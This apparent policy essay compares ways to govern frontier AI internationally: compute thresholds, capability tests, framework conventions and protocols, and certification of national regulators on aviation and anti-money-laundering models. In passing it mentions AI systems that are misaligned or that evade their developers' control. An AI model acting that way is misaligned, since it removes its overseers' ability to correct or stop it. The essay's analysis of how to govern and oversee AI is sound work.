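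Stauffacher's capability test could filter out some of those ordinary models but, read literally, it would also exempt more of the dangerous ones. If the treaty covers only models that pass both tests, an efficient model below 10²⁶ FLOP is exempt however dangerous it is. A copy of last year's most dangerous model would also be exempt, even if the treaty covered the original, because it would not go "well beyond the prior state of the art".

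### Who gets to move the line

The usual remedy is to review the threshold. Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel do this on a fixed schedule. Scholefield and colleagues prefer the safety institutes, and they also describe a proposal by Miotti and Wasil under which the parties would meet at least once a year. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, a threshold reviewed yearly will be ten times too high just before each review. Reviewing it every two months, which is close to what Heim and Koessler suggest, would keep the error to about 50%. But governments cannot ratify a new treaty every two months, so they would have to accept thresholds that someone else sets.

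Letting a panel of scientists change the treaty's compute threshold delegates real authority to them. Cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP could bring dozens of companies under the treaty without any parliament voting on it. States could keep the decision by letting the panel recommend changes and the parties approve them, though one reluctant party might then block every change. Or they could write a schedule into the treaty, such as dividing the threshold by three every year. This removes the panel's discretion, but if the compute needed for a given capability actually falls tenfold each year, the threshold will be about 37 times too high after three years.

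Capability tests address the danger more directly, but they give more power to whoever runs them, because the tester decides what counts as dangerous and can, in effect, stop a project worth billions. The science is also immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in wording can alter a model's results considerably, and that Britain's institute does not think its tests can certify a system as safe. A model that answers hard questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Because the results are so open to dispute, a government could reasonably fear that a rival's testers would fail its models for strategic reasons. If each institute tested only its own country's models, governments could instead fear that rivals' models would pass too easily. Some governments would accept these drawbacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier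 AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models) and for a possible international oversight body.

A third remedy is to start with a much lower limit. The limits in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, all below Stauffacher's. If a treaty is aimed at models as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP models, Ho's best guess implies that a limit of 10²³ would cover them for about three years before they could be trained with less compute than that. A lower limit needs fewer revisions, so it leaves the international body less discretion over the number. But it also covers many harmless models, which somebody has to license or exempt. Some of these proposals are very far from light governance, since they would let only a joint international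 laboratory work above a certain size.

AI companies have begun to discuss replacing compute with a direct measure of what training achieves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers refine it for particular tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published Anthropic's curve in reply.

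Better algorithms cannot undercut a limit on loss, because they lower the loss too. This could matter a lot. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that pretraining loss fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger runs and better methods could both have contributed, but either way a limit based on the old trend would have been badly wrong within months. Loss also has problems as a basis for a treaty. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, while a treaty would need a common test that nobody had trained on. Kaplan notes that loss does not capture the second stage of training, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Outsiders also cannot observe a loss score as they can a large data centre.

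### Does a narrower treaty cost less?

Limiting a treaty to catastrophic AI risks clearly makes it easier for most countries to accept. Kenya has no company training models near 10²⁶ FLOP, so a treaty that covers only training at that scale would leave its schools, courts, hospitals and businesses alone. The United States and China are in a different position. If a broad treaty had fifty rules, one of which limited frontier training, removing the other forty-nine would make the treaty as a whole easier for them to accept. But the remaining rule would burden them exactly as much as before, and the average burden per rule would rise.

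Stauffacher divides "sovereign AI" into control of infrastructure, the ability to train frontier models, and freedom to write national rules. His layers protect the first and third, but the binding core applies to the second, which he himself identifies as the source of the competition that makes states resist outside safety rules. He replies that no country's development is "meaningfully constrained" by a promise to avoid outcomes that would endanger everyone. That is true of outcomes, but a treaty has to restrict activities, and a training run above the threshold may turn out to be safe and extremely profitable. Governments will promise to avoid a catastrophe much more readily than they will let someone else's estimate of the risk stop their best laboratory.

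Military AI makes this harder. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have their treaty cover military models as well as civilian ones, because an exemption would let a state move a forbidden project to its defence ministry. But states guard their military programmes most closely, and governments have so far preferred to exempt them. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence.

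A narrow treaty may still be possible despite these difficulties. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their most important missiles in agreements that covered little else. Each accepted rules that greatly restricted it because it badly wanted the same rules to bind the other. So whether the two leading AI powers would accept a narrow treaty depends less on its scope than on whether each fears the other's unrestrained development more than it values its own.

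### Will the scope spread?

Governments that distrust international bodies may doubt that a narrow treaty would stay narrow. The history of the banking rules gives this doubt some support. Regulators agreed on the global list of banks in 2011, extended the approach to domestically important banks in 2012, and added nine insurers in 2013. An AI treaty could expand in the same way, from biological weapons to disinformation and then to anything else a majority of parties objects to. Its scope could also grow without an amendment, because a fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs get larger.

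Stauffacher proposes keeping the core narrow and resisting any expansion. A legal safeguard would be more reliable than restraint. The parties could let a technical body change the compute threshold but require a new ratified agreement to add a hazard to the list. They could also set a floor below which the threshold may not fall without their fresh consent. However, a floor that protects small developers from creeping regulation would also protect one that has learned to build something dangerous. Expansion is not always permanent, since regulators stopped listing insurers in 2022.

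### What about the harms it leaves out?

Many developing countries have the opposite worry, that a treaty on catastrophes will ignore the damage they already expect. Scholefield and colleagues exclude job losses, environmental damage and global inequality, saying that the safety measures they discuss do not directly apply to these problems. Stauffacher lists the loss of jobs in call centres, transcription and junior software work among the problems facing poorer countries. National discretion does little to prevent such losses, because a government can regulate AI at home but cannot make a foreign company keep a local call centre open once a chatbot does the work more cheaply.

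He also describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, during hostilities in which one side saw them as military infrastructure. The outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A treaty about escaped or misused AI models would not have covered this large-scale cross-border harm.

Defenders of a narrow treaty can reply that an engineered pandemic would probably hit countries with weak health systems hardest, and that tying a ban on dangerous training to labour policy would delay both. They can add that a narrow treaty would not prevent a second one on jobs or infrastructure. But poorer states would have less to bargain with in the second negotiation, because they would already have given the major powers the signatures they wanted. Stauffacher largely accepts this point and argues that no binding treaty will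 win broad support unless access to AI is part of the same deal.

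## How would a framework convention with optional protocols work?

States can include access to AI and limits on dangerous training in the same deal without settling both at once. They can start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Each protocol needs its own ratifications, and an optional protocol binds only the parties that join it. For example, 150 governments might sign a convention on safe and widely shared AI. A few years later, the United States and China might join a protocol that limits training runs, and a larger group might join one that gives poorer countries computing power.

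Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), ask whether this model suits AI. They find three kinds of clause in a typical framework convention. The first sets objectives for the whole system, including future protocols. The second contains binding but broad commitments, such as a duty to "develop policies and strategies". The third creates institutions, usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where governments review the treaty and negotiate protocols.

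A state therefore gives up very little sovereignty by joining the convention. In return, it gets a seat in the protocol negotiations, which partly addresses the complaint of countries like Kenya that others write the rules without them. Most protocols are open only to the convention's parties, so a state that stays out at the beginning loses that influence.

### How states choose their level of commitment

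Parties usually opt in to protocols, so a protocol binds only those that accept it. In 1995 the United States joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. It accepted two of the protocols then, but did not accept the one on incendiary weapons until 14 years later.

Under an opt-out rule, silence counts as consent. For example, changes to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. The United States rejected the 2024 changes in July 2025, and two months later they took effect for most other countries. A government is legally as free to refuse as it is under an opt-in rule, but it has to refuse openly. A slow parliament also no longer delays the changes for everyone.

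Reservations allow finer adjustments. When the United States finally accepted the incendiary protocol, it reserved the right to drop such weapons on military targets in populated areas if it judged that the alternatives would harm more civilians. Under the general law of treaties, a reservation also changes the other parties' obligations to the reserving state in the same way. If China exempted its military data centres from a duty to report training runs, the other parties would not have to report training runs at their own military data centres to China. The ozone, climate and tobacco conventions forbid reservations altogether. Optional protocols make reservations less necessary, since a reluctant state can decline to join a protocol.

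A government may also be willing to limit itself only if its rivals do the same. Entry-into-force conditions help because a treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, needed 55 parties, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI protocol could use shares of computing power instead of emissions. Given the American share of about 75% and the Chinese share of about 15%, a 55% threshold would let the protocol start without China but not without the United States. Requiring both countries would take a threshold above 85%, which would allow either one to prevent the protocol from starting.

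Technical annexes hold the details that states expect to change, which in an AI treaty would include the compute threshold. Often the parties can amend an annex by vote, and the new version binds everyone except those who object within a set period. This spares them a new round of ratification whenever developers find a more efficient way to train models. However, the state that most wants to exceed the new limit is the most likely to object. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission used this kind of procedure to set commercial catch limits at zero. Norway objected in time and still hunts whales commercially without breaking the treaty.

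### Two proposals for AI

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a very light convention and a very heavy protocol. They wrote the paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Their convention would commit the parties to beneficial, safe and inclusive AI and set principles for later negotiations. One principle is that joint action must be strong enough to work but "infringe as little as possible on state sovereignty". The convention would create a conference of the parties and perhaps no other institution, since arguments over new bodies would delay the agreement. The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, including access to AI tools, sharing the income from AI, military uses and AI that manipulates people.

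The protocol on safety and security would come early. Its parties would promise not to allow any AI system under their control that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, to enforce international standards and to cooperate with verification. The rules would depend on how dangerous a system is. Systems with negligible global risk would face no common rules. Systems with manageable risk would need a licence, which national regulators could issue under common standards. To keep companies and countries from neglecting safety in a race, only a joint international laboratory could develop and run systems with higher but still tolerable risk. Nobody could develop a system of unacceptable risk until better safety methods had reduced the risk.

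A council would set the thresholds and decide on sanctions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor the parties, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to give most weight to the more pessimistic estimates when scientists disagree about a system's danger.

This protocol resembles the agency treaty that governments like Washington's reject, and a state would have to join without knowing how much sovereignty it would give up. National regulators would keep charge of nearly everything if AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it. If AI advances quickly and researchers do not learn to control it, many of the most advanced systems would have to move to the joint laboratory, which would itself refrain from training the most powerful models it could. A core group of states could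 start the protocol, but countries that want to build frontier AI could stay out only at first, because the paper proposes that the protocol eventually apply to everyone and, in the dangerous case, keep computing power from anyone outside the system.

Villalobos and Maas are more worried about the vagueness of the convention itself. They see good reasons to start broadly. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might write one treaty on model safety while China and developing countries write another on sharing benefits. A flexible treaty also suits a technology with unpredictable effects, because detailed treaties are very hard to amend. But governments may treat the vague minimum as all they need to do. The international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, whose work they draw on, adds that states tend to choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and that they face the same deadlock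 when they negotiate the protocol.

They therefore recommend a hybrid, with firm duties where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste is an example. It contains detailed rules on shipping waste but left liability for damage to a later protocol. (States adopted that protocol in 1999, and 25 years later it had still not entered into force.)

The AI convention itself would ban certain advanced systems, such as those that can plan far ahead, those that may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and those that many people could easily misuse. An international body would begin verifying compliance immediately. If governments would not accept that, the convention should at least contain a basic verification system that the conference of the parties could develop without a new protocol. The convention would also list the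 protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and could make access to markets or to the benefits of AI depend on compliance.

The hybrid works only if states agree on enough obligations to fill the firm part. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to a growing view that some kinds of AI should be off limits. But no government opposes trustworthy AI, so support for it doesn't show that states agree on specific obligations. A ban on systems that plan far ahead would now apply to products that companies sell for their ability to carry out long tasks alone. Deadlines would be of limited help, because a treaty that obliges states to negotiate cannot make them agree. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has obliged its parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament since 1970.

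### Why the ozone treaties moved fast

Past framework conventions differ enormously in how long the second step took.

| Convention | Protocol | Time between the two texts | Protocol in force | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (Vienna, March 1985) | Montreal, September 1987: cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals | 2.5 years | January 1989 | Eventually every country |
| Climate (May 1992) | Kyoto, December 1997: emission limits for industrialized countries | 5.6 years | February 2005 | Most countries, but never the United States; China joined without a limit |
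| Tobacco (May 2003) | Illicit trade, November 2012: controls on the supply chain | 9.5 years | September 2018 | Fewer than half of the convention's parties in the first ten years |
| Conventional weapons (October 1980) | Three protocols with the convention itself | None | December 1983 | Each state chose at least two protocols |

The two main protocols to the 1992 biodiversity convention were also slow to take effect. According to Villalobos and Maas, they entered into force ten and twenty-one years after the convention did.

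The ozone negotiators had a head start on a protocol because governments had already argued during the Vienna talks over limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. When the governments failed to agree, they adopted the convention without limits and passed a resolution to continue work on a protocol. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

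The economics probably mattered more. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. American producers expected regulation at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. The US government estimated that the value of preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost of the cuts to the country, even if it acted alone. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, and the protocol restricted trade with states that stayed out.

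The Montreal Protocol could also become stricter without a new treaty. It began by requiring industrialized countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. A large enough majority of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it, without fresh ratification. In practice, they have decided by consensus. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialized countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A similar rule for AI would let the parties lower a compute threshold quickly, but a government wary of foreign authority would have to accept that others could outvote it.

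Regulating AI shares one advantage with protecting the ozone layer, since only a few companies can train frontier models. But it lacks the main advantage that a country giving up CFCs on its own still protected its people and lost little, because a country that stops training frontier models on its own may fall behind and remain exposed to its rivals' AI. AI companies also have no harmless substitute to sell.

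In this respect AI is more like climate change. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that set limits for industrialized countries but none for developing ones. The United States signed the protocol anyway and never ratified it. Because the United States produced over a third of the emissions that counted towards the 55% condition, nearly all the other large industrialized emitters had to join, and the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it in late 2004.

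The tobacco precedent is also discouraging. Most governments lose tax revenue to cigarette smuggling, yet negotiators took nine and a half years after the convention to finish the protocol against it. China, which produces and consumes more cigarettes than any other country, signed the protocol in 2013 but had not ratified it ten years later.

The conventional weapons treaty avoided the gap because diplomats negotiated its first protocols along with it. One of these bans weapons that hardly any army wanted, those whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. The parties decide by consensus, so later work has often stalled. They could not agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, so supporters of a ban concluded a separate treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Talks on autonomous weapons began under the convention in 2014 and had produced no protocol a decade later. But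 in 1995 the parties did ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had come to depend on them, which is an encouraging precedent for AI capabilities that no state has yet built.

### The Council of Europe's convention

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has a conference of the parties, requires each party to report within two years of joining on what it has done, and allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. It does not focus on catastrophic risk, but it shows how far negotiators went to accommodate states that disagreed about regulation.

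The Council of Europe convention's rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each party chooses between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice and can change it at any time. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the duties to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen unspecified other measures.

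The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) had always wanted private companies within the treaty's scope. The choice also makes it hard for one party to know what another has promised. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that unclear obligations are especially risky here because private companies develop and deploy so much of the AI.

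A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. In remarks that SecurityWeek published, Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called the principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them.

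For catastrophic risk, the exclusion of research matters at least as much. The Council of Europe's convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore would not normally cover a company's training run, whatever its size, and would do almost nothing to prevent a system from escaping human control before release.

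The convention's other requirements are also light. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations, and parties may carry out the treaty through existing laws. Even so, ratification has been slow. By late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

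The EU ratified in May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The organization's November list showed no others as of the 26th. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month wait. If three more signatories ratified in December, it would enter into force in April 2027 at the earliest, more than two and a half years after it opened for signature. The low count somewhat understates the treaty's support, since the EU's ratification covers 27 countries on matters where the EU has authority. Still, undemanding rules have not led to quick ratification, and the states with the leading AI companies are no closer to limits on training.

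### Could an AI protocol arrive in time?

Even at the pace of the ozone treaties, two and a half years would pass between the convention and the text of the first protocol. In that time, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about sixteenfold if training efficiency triples every year, and more than three-hundredfold if it improves tenfold every year. The first climate protocol took effect almost thirteen years after the climate convention was adopted, which is longer than large language models have existed.

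States can shorten some of this process by applying an agreement provisionally before it enters into force, which the law of treaties allows. Governments provisionally applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Ratification can also be quick when large states want it. The Paris climate agreement entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption, although it let each country choose its own emissions target. Neither method can produce agreement on the limits themselves, which took the most time in the ozone talks and would probably do so with AI.

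Optional protocols also let states accept only the parts of a bargain they like. The United States could join a protocol on dangerous training but skip the one on access, leaving poorer countries bound by restrictions without the chips they expected in return. If it skipped the training protocol instead, China would have little reason to join that protocol. Requiring both countries to ratify before the protocol takes effect would protect each from being bound alone, but would not persuade either to join.

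The convention might even make limits less likely, if leaders could answer public pressure by pointing to a treaty they had already signed. Villalobos and Maas cite research attributing the delay in cutting emissions at least partly to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties. They also argue that a vague agreement may be better than leaving most of AI unregulated, since the conference of the parties can gradually fill the gaps. That argument is strong where governments would otherwise do nothing, but weak if two powers are ready to accept a firm limit and the wider negotiation distracts them from it.

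Negotiating the first protocol together with the convention would reduce the delay and make it harder for states to stop at general promises. The conventional weapons treaty shows that this is possible. Its rule that each party must accept at least two protocols could also help prevent states from accepting only the parts of an AI bargain they like. States could make the protocols on training and access a single package, so that a country had to join both to become a party. The training protocol might begin with a duty to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set in an annex that the parties could revise. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the convention and its first protocols as soon as possible, with improvements to follow. But a package removes some of the freedom that makes a framework convention attractive to wary states. A government that dislikes training limits could no longer join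 the convention without accepting them, and it might refuse to sign anything.

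## Can each state apply shared AI standards through its own law?

Under national implementation, each state licenses and supervises its own developers and punishes those that break the agreed rules. For example, if a treaty required a licence for every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, Britain could give the job to a new agency and Japan to an existing ministry. Both would lose the freedom to choose a weaker standard, but each would decide how to meet the agreed one.

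This division of labour follows from subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made at the lowest level that can make them effectively. For AI, the practical test is whether a state can contain a harm alone. A government can ban chatbots in its schools, and its courts can deal with an employer whose software unfairly rejects job applicants. But no government can use its own law to stop a foreign developer from losing control of an AI system, or to keep out a pathogen designed abroad with AI. Many cases fall in between. A country can punish its citizens for making sexual deepfakes, but they may be using a model released for free in another country.

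A harm that crosses borders calls for a common standard, but an international body need not issue the licences. A national regulator knows the local law and can send officers to a data centre the same day. However, subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made at the most local level capable of making them, supports national licensing only where the state can do it well, so a country without a competent regulator has a weak claim to issue its own licences.

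### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Governments would also want to know whether other countries' regulators were doing their jobs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to check this. Under its approach, called jurisdictional certification, the organization would certify whole countries rather than individual companies or models.

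Suppose Canada wanted a certificate. Its parliament would first write the organization's standards into Canadian law. Trager and colleagues sketch a version with three licences. A developer would need one for each model above a threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to tell the Canadian regulator about the data, hardware and training procedure before it began. The company would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third, and could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. (At the chip speed assumed earlier, a centre of that size would take about a month to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and about eight years to complete one of 10²⁶.)

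The organization would then check whether Canada's law met the standards and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. If Canada failed, certified countries could refuse products with Canadian AI in their supply chains and stop selling Canada advanced chips. They would do this under their own laws, so the organization would not need the power to punish anyone. The organization could also make these trade limits a condition of certification, so a country that stopped enforcing them would lose its certificate.

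Developers' secrets would stay with their home regulator, an arrangement Trager and colleagues call a "firewall" between companies and the international body. This makes the design much easier for the United States and China to accept than an agency with its own inspectors. But it also means the auditors would judge a regulator mainly by its laws, staff and records, so they could not easily tell whether it had overlooked a dangerous model.

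### What aviation audits find

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited national regulators in a similar way since 1999. Its auditors use a list of 790 questions about a country's aviation law, inspectors, licences and enforcement. A country's score is the share of applicable questions on which the auditors find it satisfactory. ICAO had audited 187 states by the end of 2024, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

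The average score of the 159 states that ICAO compared rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. States did best at passing basic aviation laws (78.3%) and worst at resolving safety problems they had already identified (57.1%). The gap was wider in western and central Africa, where the scores were 82.6% and 35.7%. AI audits would probably show a similar gap, because a state can copy another country's law in months but may need years to find and train people who can evaluate a frontier model.

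Scores can also fall. When ICAO compared successive audits, it found 50 cases of improvement, averaging 21 points, and 39 of decline, averaging 15. An old audit is therefore poor evidence of how a regulator performs today, and ICAO's audits are often old. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records only 20 audits and related activities in 2025, and seven postponements. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once, which would be far too slow for AI.

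The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline. Individual states impose the penalties, above all the United States, whose Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator does not, the FAA puts its country in Category 2. That country's airlines then cannot start new services to the United States, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those carriers' flights under a US flight code.

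Thailand entered Category 2 in 2015, partly because it had too few technical officers, and stayed there until April 2025, according to The Star's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Mexico left Category 2 after 28 months, with repeated visits from American experts to help its regulator, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). China's regulator has a Category 1 rating in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), so China has accepted an American judgement of one of its regulators where access to the American market depended on it.

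The FAA's first assessments found that two-thirds of foreign regulators did not meet the standards. By 2022, 90% of rated countries did. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) presents this as evidence that the programme works. The figure makes the programme look somewhat better than it is, because since 2013 the FAA has dropped countries from the list if they have no air links with the United States for several years and little contact with the agency. Broderick's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program* counts 78 countries in Category 1 and five in Category 2, together less than half of ICAO's membership.

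A downgrade also works only on a country that has something to lose. When the FAA (2022) downgraded Russia in April 2022, the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines over the invasion of Ukraine, so the downgrade had little effect on them.

Aviation regulators also have the advantage of frequent evidence of their mistakes, which AI regulators may lack. Airlines had 85 accidents in 2025, four of them fatal, according to Asian Aviation's *ICAO safety report spotlights aviation’s progress and urgent challenge* (2026). Investigators can learn from the other 81 before anyone dies from the same faults. With AI, a catastrophe might be the first clear sign that a certified regulator was not doing its job.

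### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, does similar work without a treaty. It has issued 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries check whether a state has put these into law and use eleven further tests to judge whether the law works. A country with serious weaknesses that promises to fix them goes on the FATF's so-called *grey list* (2026) and faces closer monitoring. A separate blacklist covers the worst cases, such as North Korea.

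Grey-listing can be expensive for a country even if no government imposes sanctions, because foreign banks see more risk in dealing with it and become more careful. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated for the International Monetary Fund that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP. Shortly before FATF listed Malta, The Shift News calculated in *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted* that a fall of this size would be €247 million for the country.

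An Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, finds a fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, a sixth to a third as much. It notes that firms may react during the evaluation, before the listing itself, in which case its estimate is too low. Even the lower estimate is a substantial loss for a poor country.

Many governments respond by changing their rules. In October 2025 FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa from its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring after they completed the measures it had asked for, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). In June 2026 it removed Algeria and Namibia and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). Trager and colleagues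 cite FATF's own figures, in which the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But they acknowledge that trends in money laundering are very hard to measure, so it is unclear whether better rules reduced crime.

FATF has been more lenient with its most powerful members. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, yet the country has never been on the grey list. Congress created an ownership register in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The same problem would be worse in an AI certification system, because the regulators that most need checking are American and Chinese. If the certifying organization was willing to fail only small countries, it would have no effect on most frontier training.

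### Which domestic laws could serve now?

Several governments already have AI rules that an international standard could build on.

| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest duties for models presumed to pose "systemic risk", above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
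| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; strictest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Registration open; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
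| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in China, whatever the model's size | Respect content rules; services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration | In force since August 2023 |

A third American state, Illinois, has a frontier AI law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). But *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that, as of 4 November 2026, Congress had passed no law with general rules for private AI systems. The lack of a federal law would complicate American participation in a treaty, because the federal government would be answerable to the other parties for the whole country, even if the only regulator worked for New York and the state legislature later repealed its law.

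California and New York define the danger in almost the same way. New York's law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). This definition is close to what a treaty on catastrophic risk would need. Penalties differ much more. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas the EU can fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

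None of the three Western laws sets a common level of danger at which a developer must stop. California and New York require each large developer to publish its own safety framework, so two companies can choose very different limits and both obey the law. The EU's AI code of practice also lets developers define which risks are acceptable, although the Commission can challenge their definitions. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically withhold a model that had not passed an independent safety test.

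*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of a first domestic law, but transparency rules leave an international auditor little to measure except whether companies kept commitments they wrote themselves.

China's technical standard for generative AI sets a pass mark. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. But the test mainly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, which a narrow treaty would leave to each government. China's generative AI measures also exempt research and models not offered to the Chinese public, so they do not restrict training runs themselves.

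The four sets of rules therefore share no test that would show whether a model is safe enough. Incident reporting is a more realistic first standard, since the EU, California and New York already require it. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York pass its confidential reports to other American states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Countries could build something similar among themselves. Reports would tell other governments about accidents, but they would not stop a dangerous project before it caused one.

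### Accepting one another's tests

If countries did agree on tests, they could save developers from repeating them through mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's test results or certificates as if they were its own. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has done this for chemicals since 1981. A laboratory that follows the agreed methods and submits to government inspection can test a pesticide in one member country, and regulators in the others must accept the data. Each government still decides whether to allow the pesticide, so it gives up little sovereignty.

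The network of national AI safety and security institutes is the obvious place to develop such tests for AI. Britain set up the first institute in November 2023. A year later nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya but not China, joined the EU in launching an international network in San Francisco. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model to learn how differences in their methods affected the results. The chemical testers had agreed on methods before they promised to accept one another's data, and the AI institutes are still working towards agreement on methods. They also have limited authority. The British and American institutes began by testing models under voluntary agreements with developers.

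Mutual recognition with China would be even harder. A shared test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would contain dangerous questions, and either side could train its models to do well on questions it had seen. The institutes could start with less sensitive matters, such as how to record a test so that another team can repeat it.

### Weak and captured regulators

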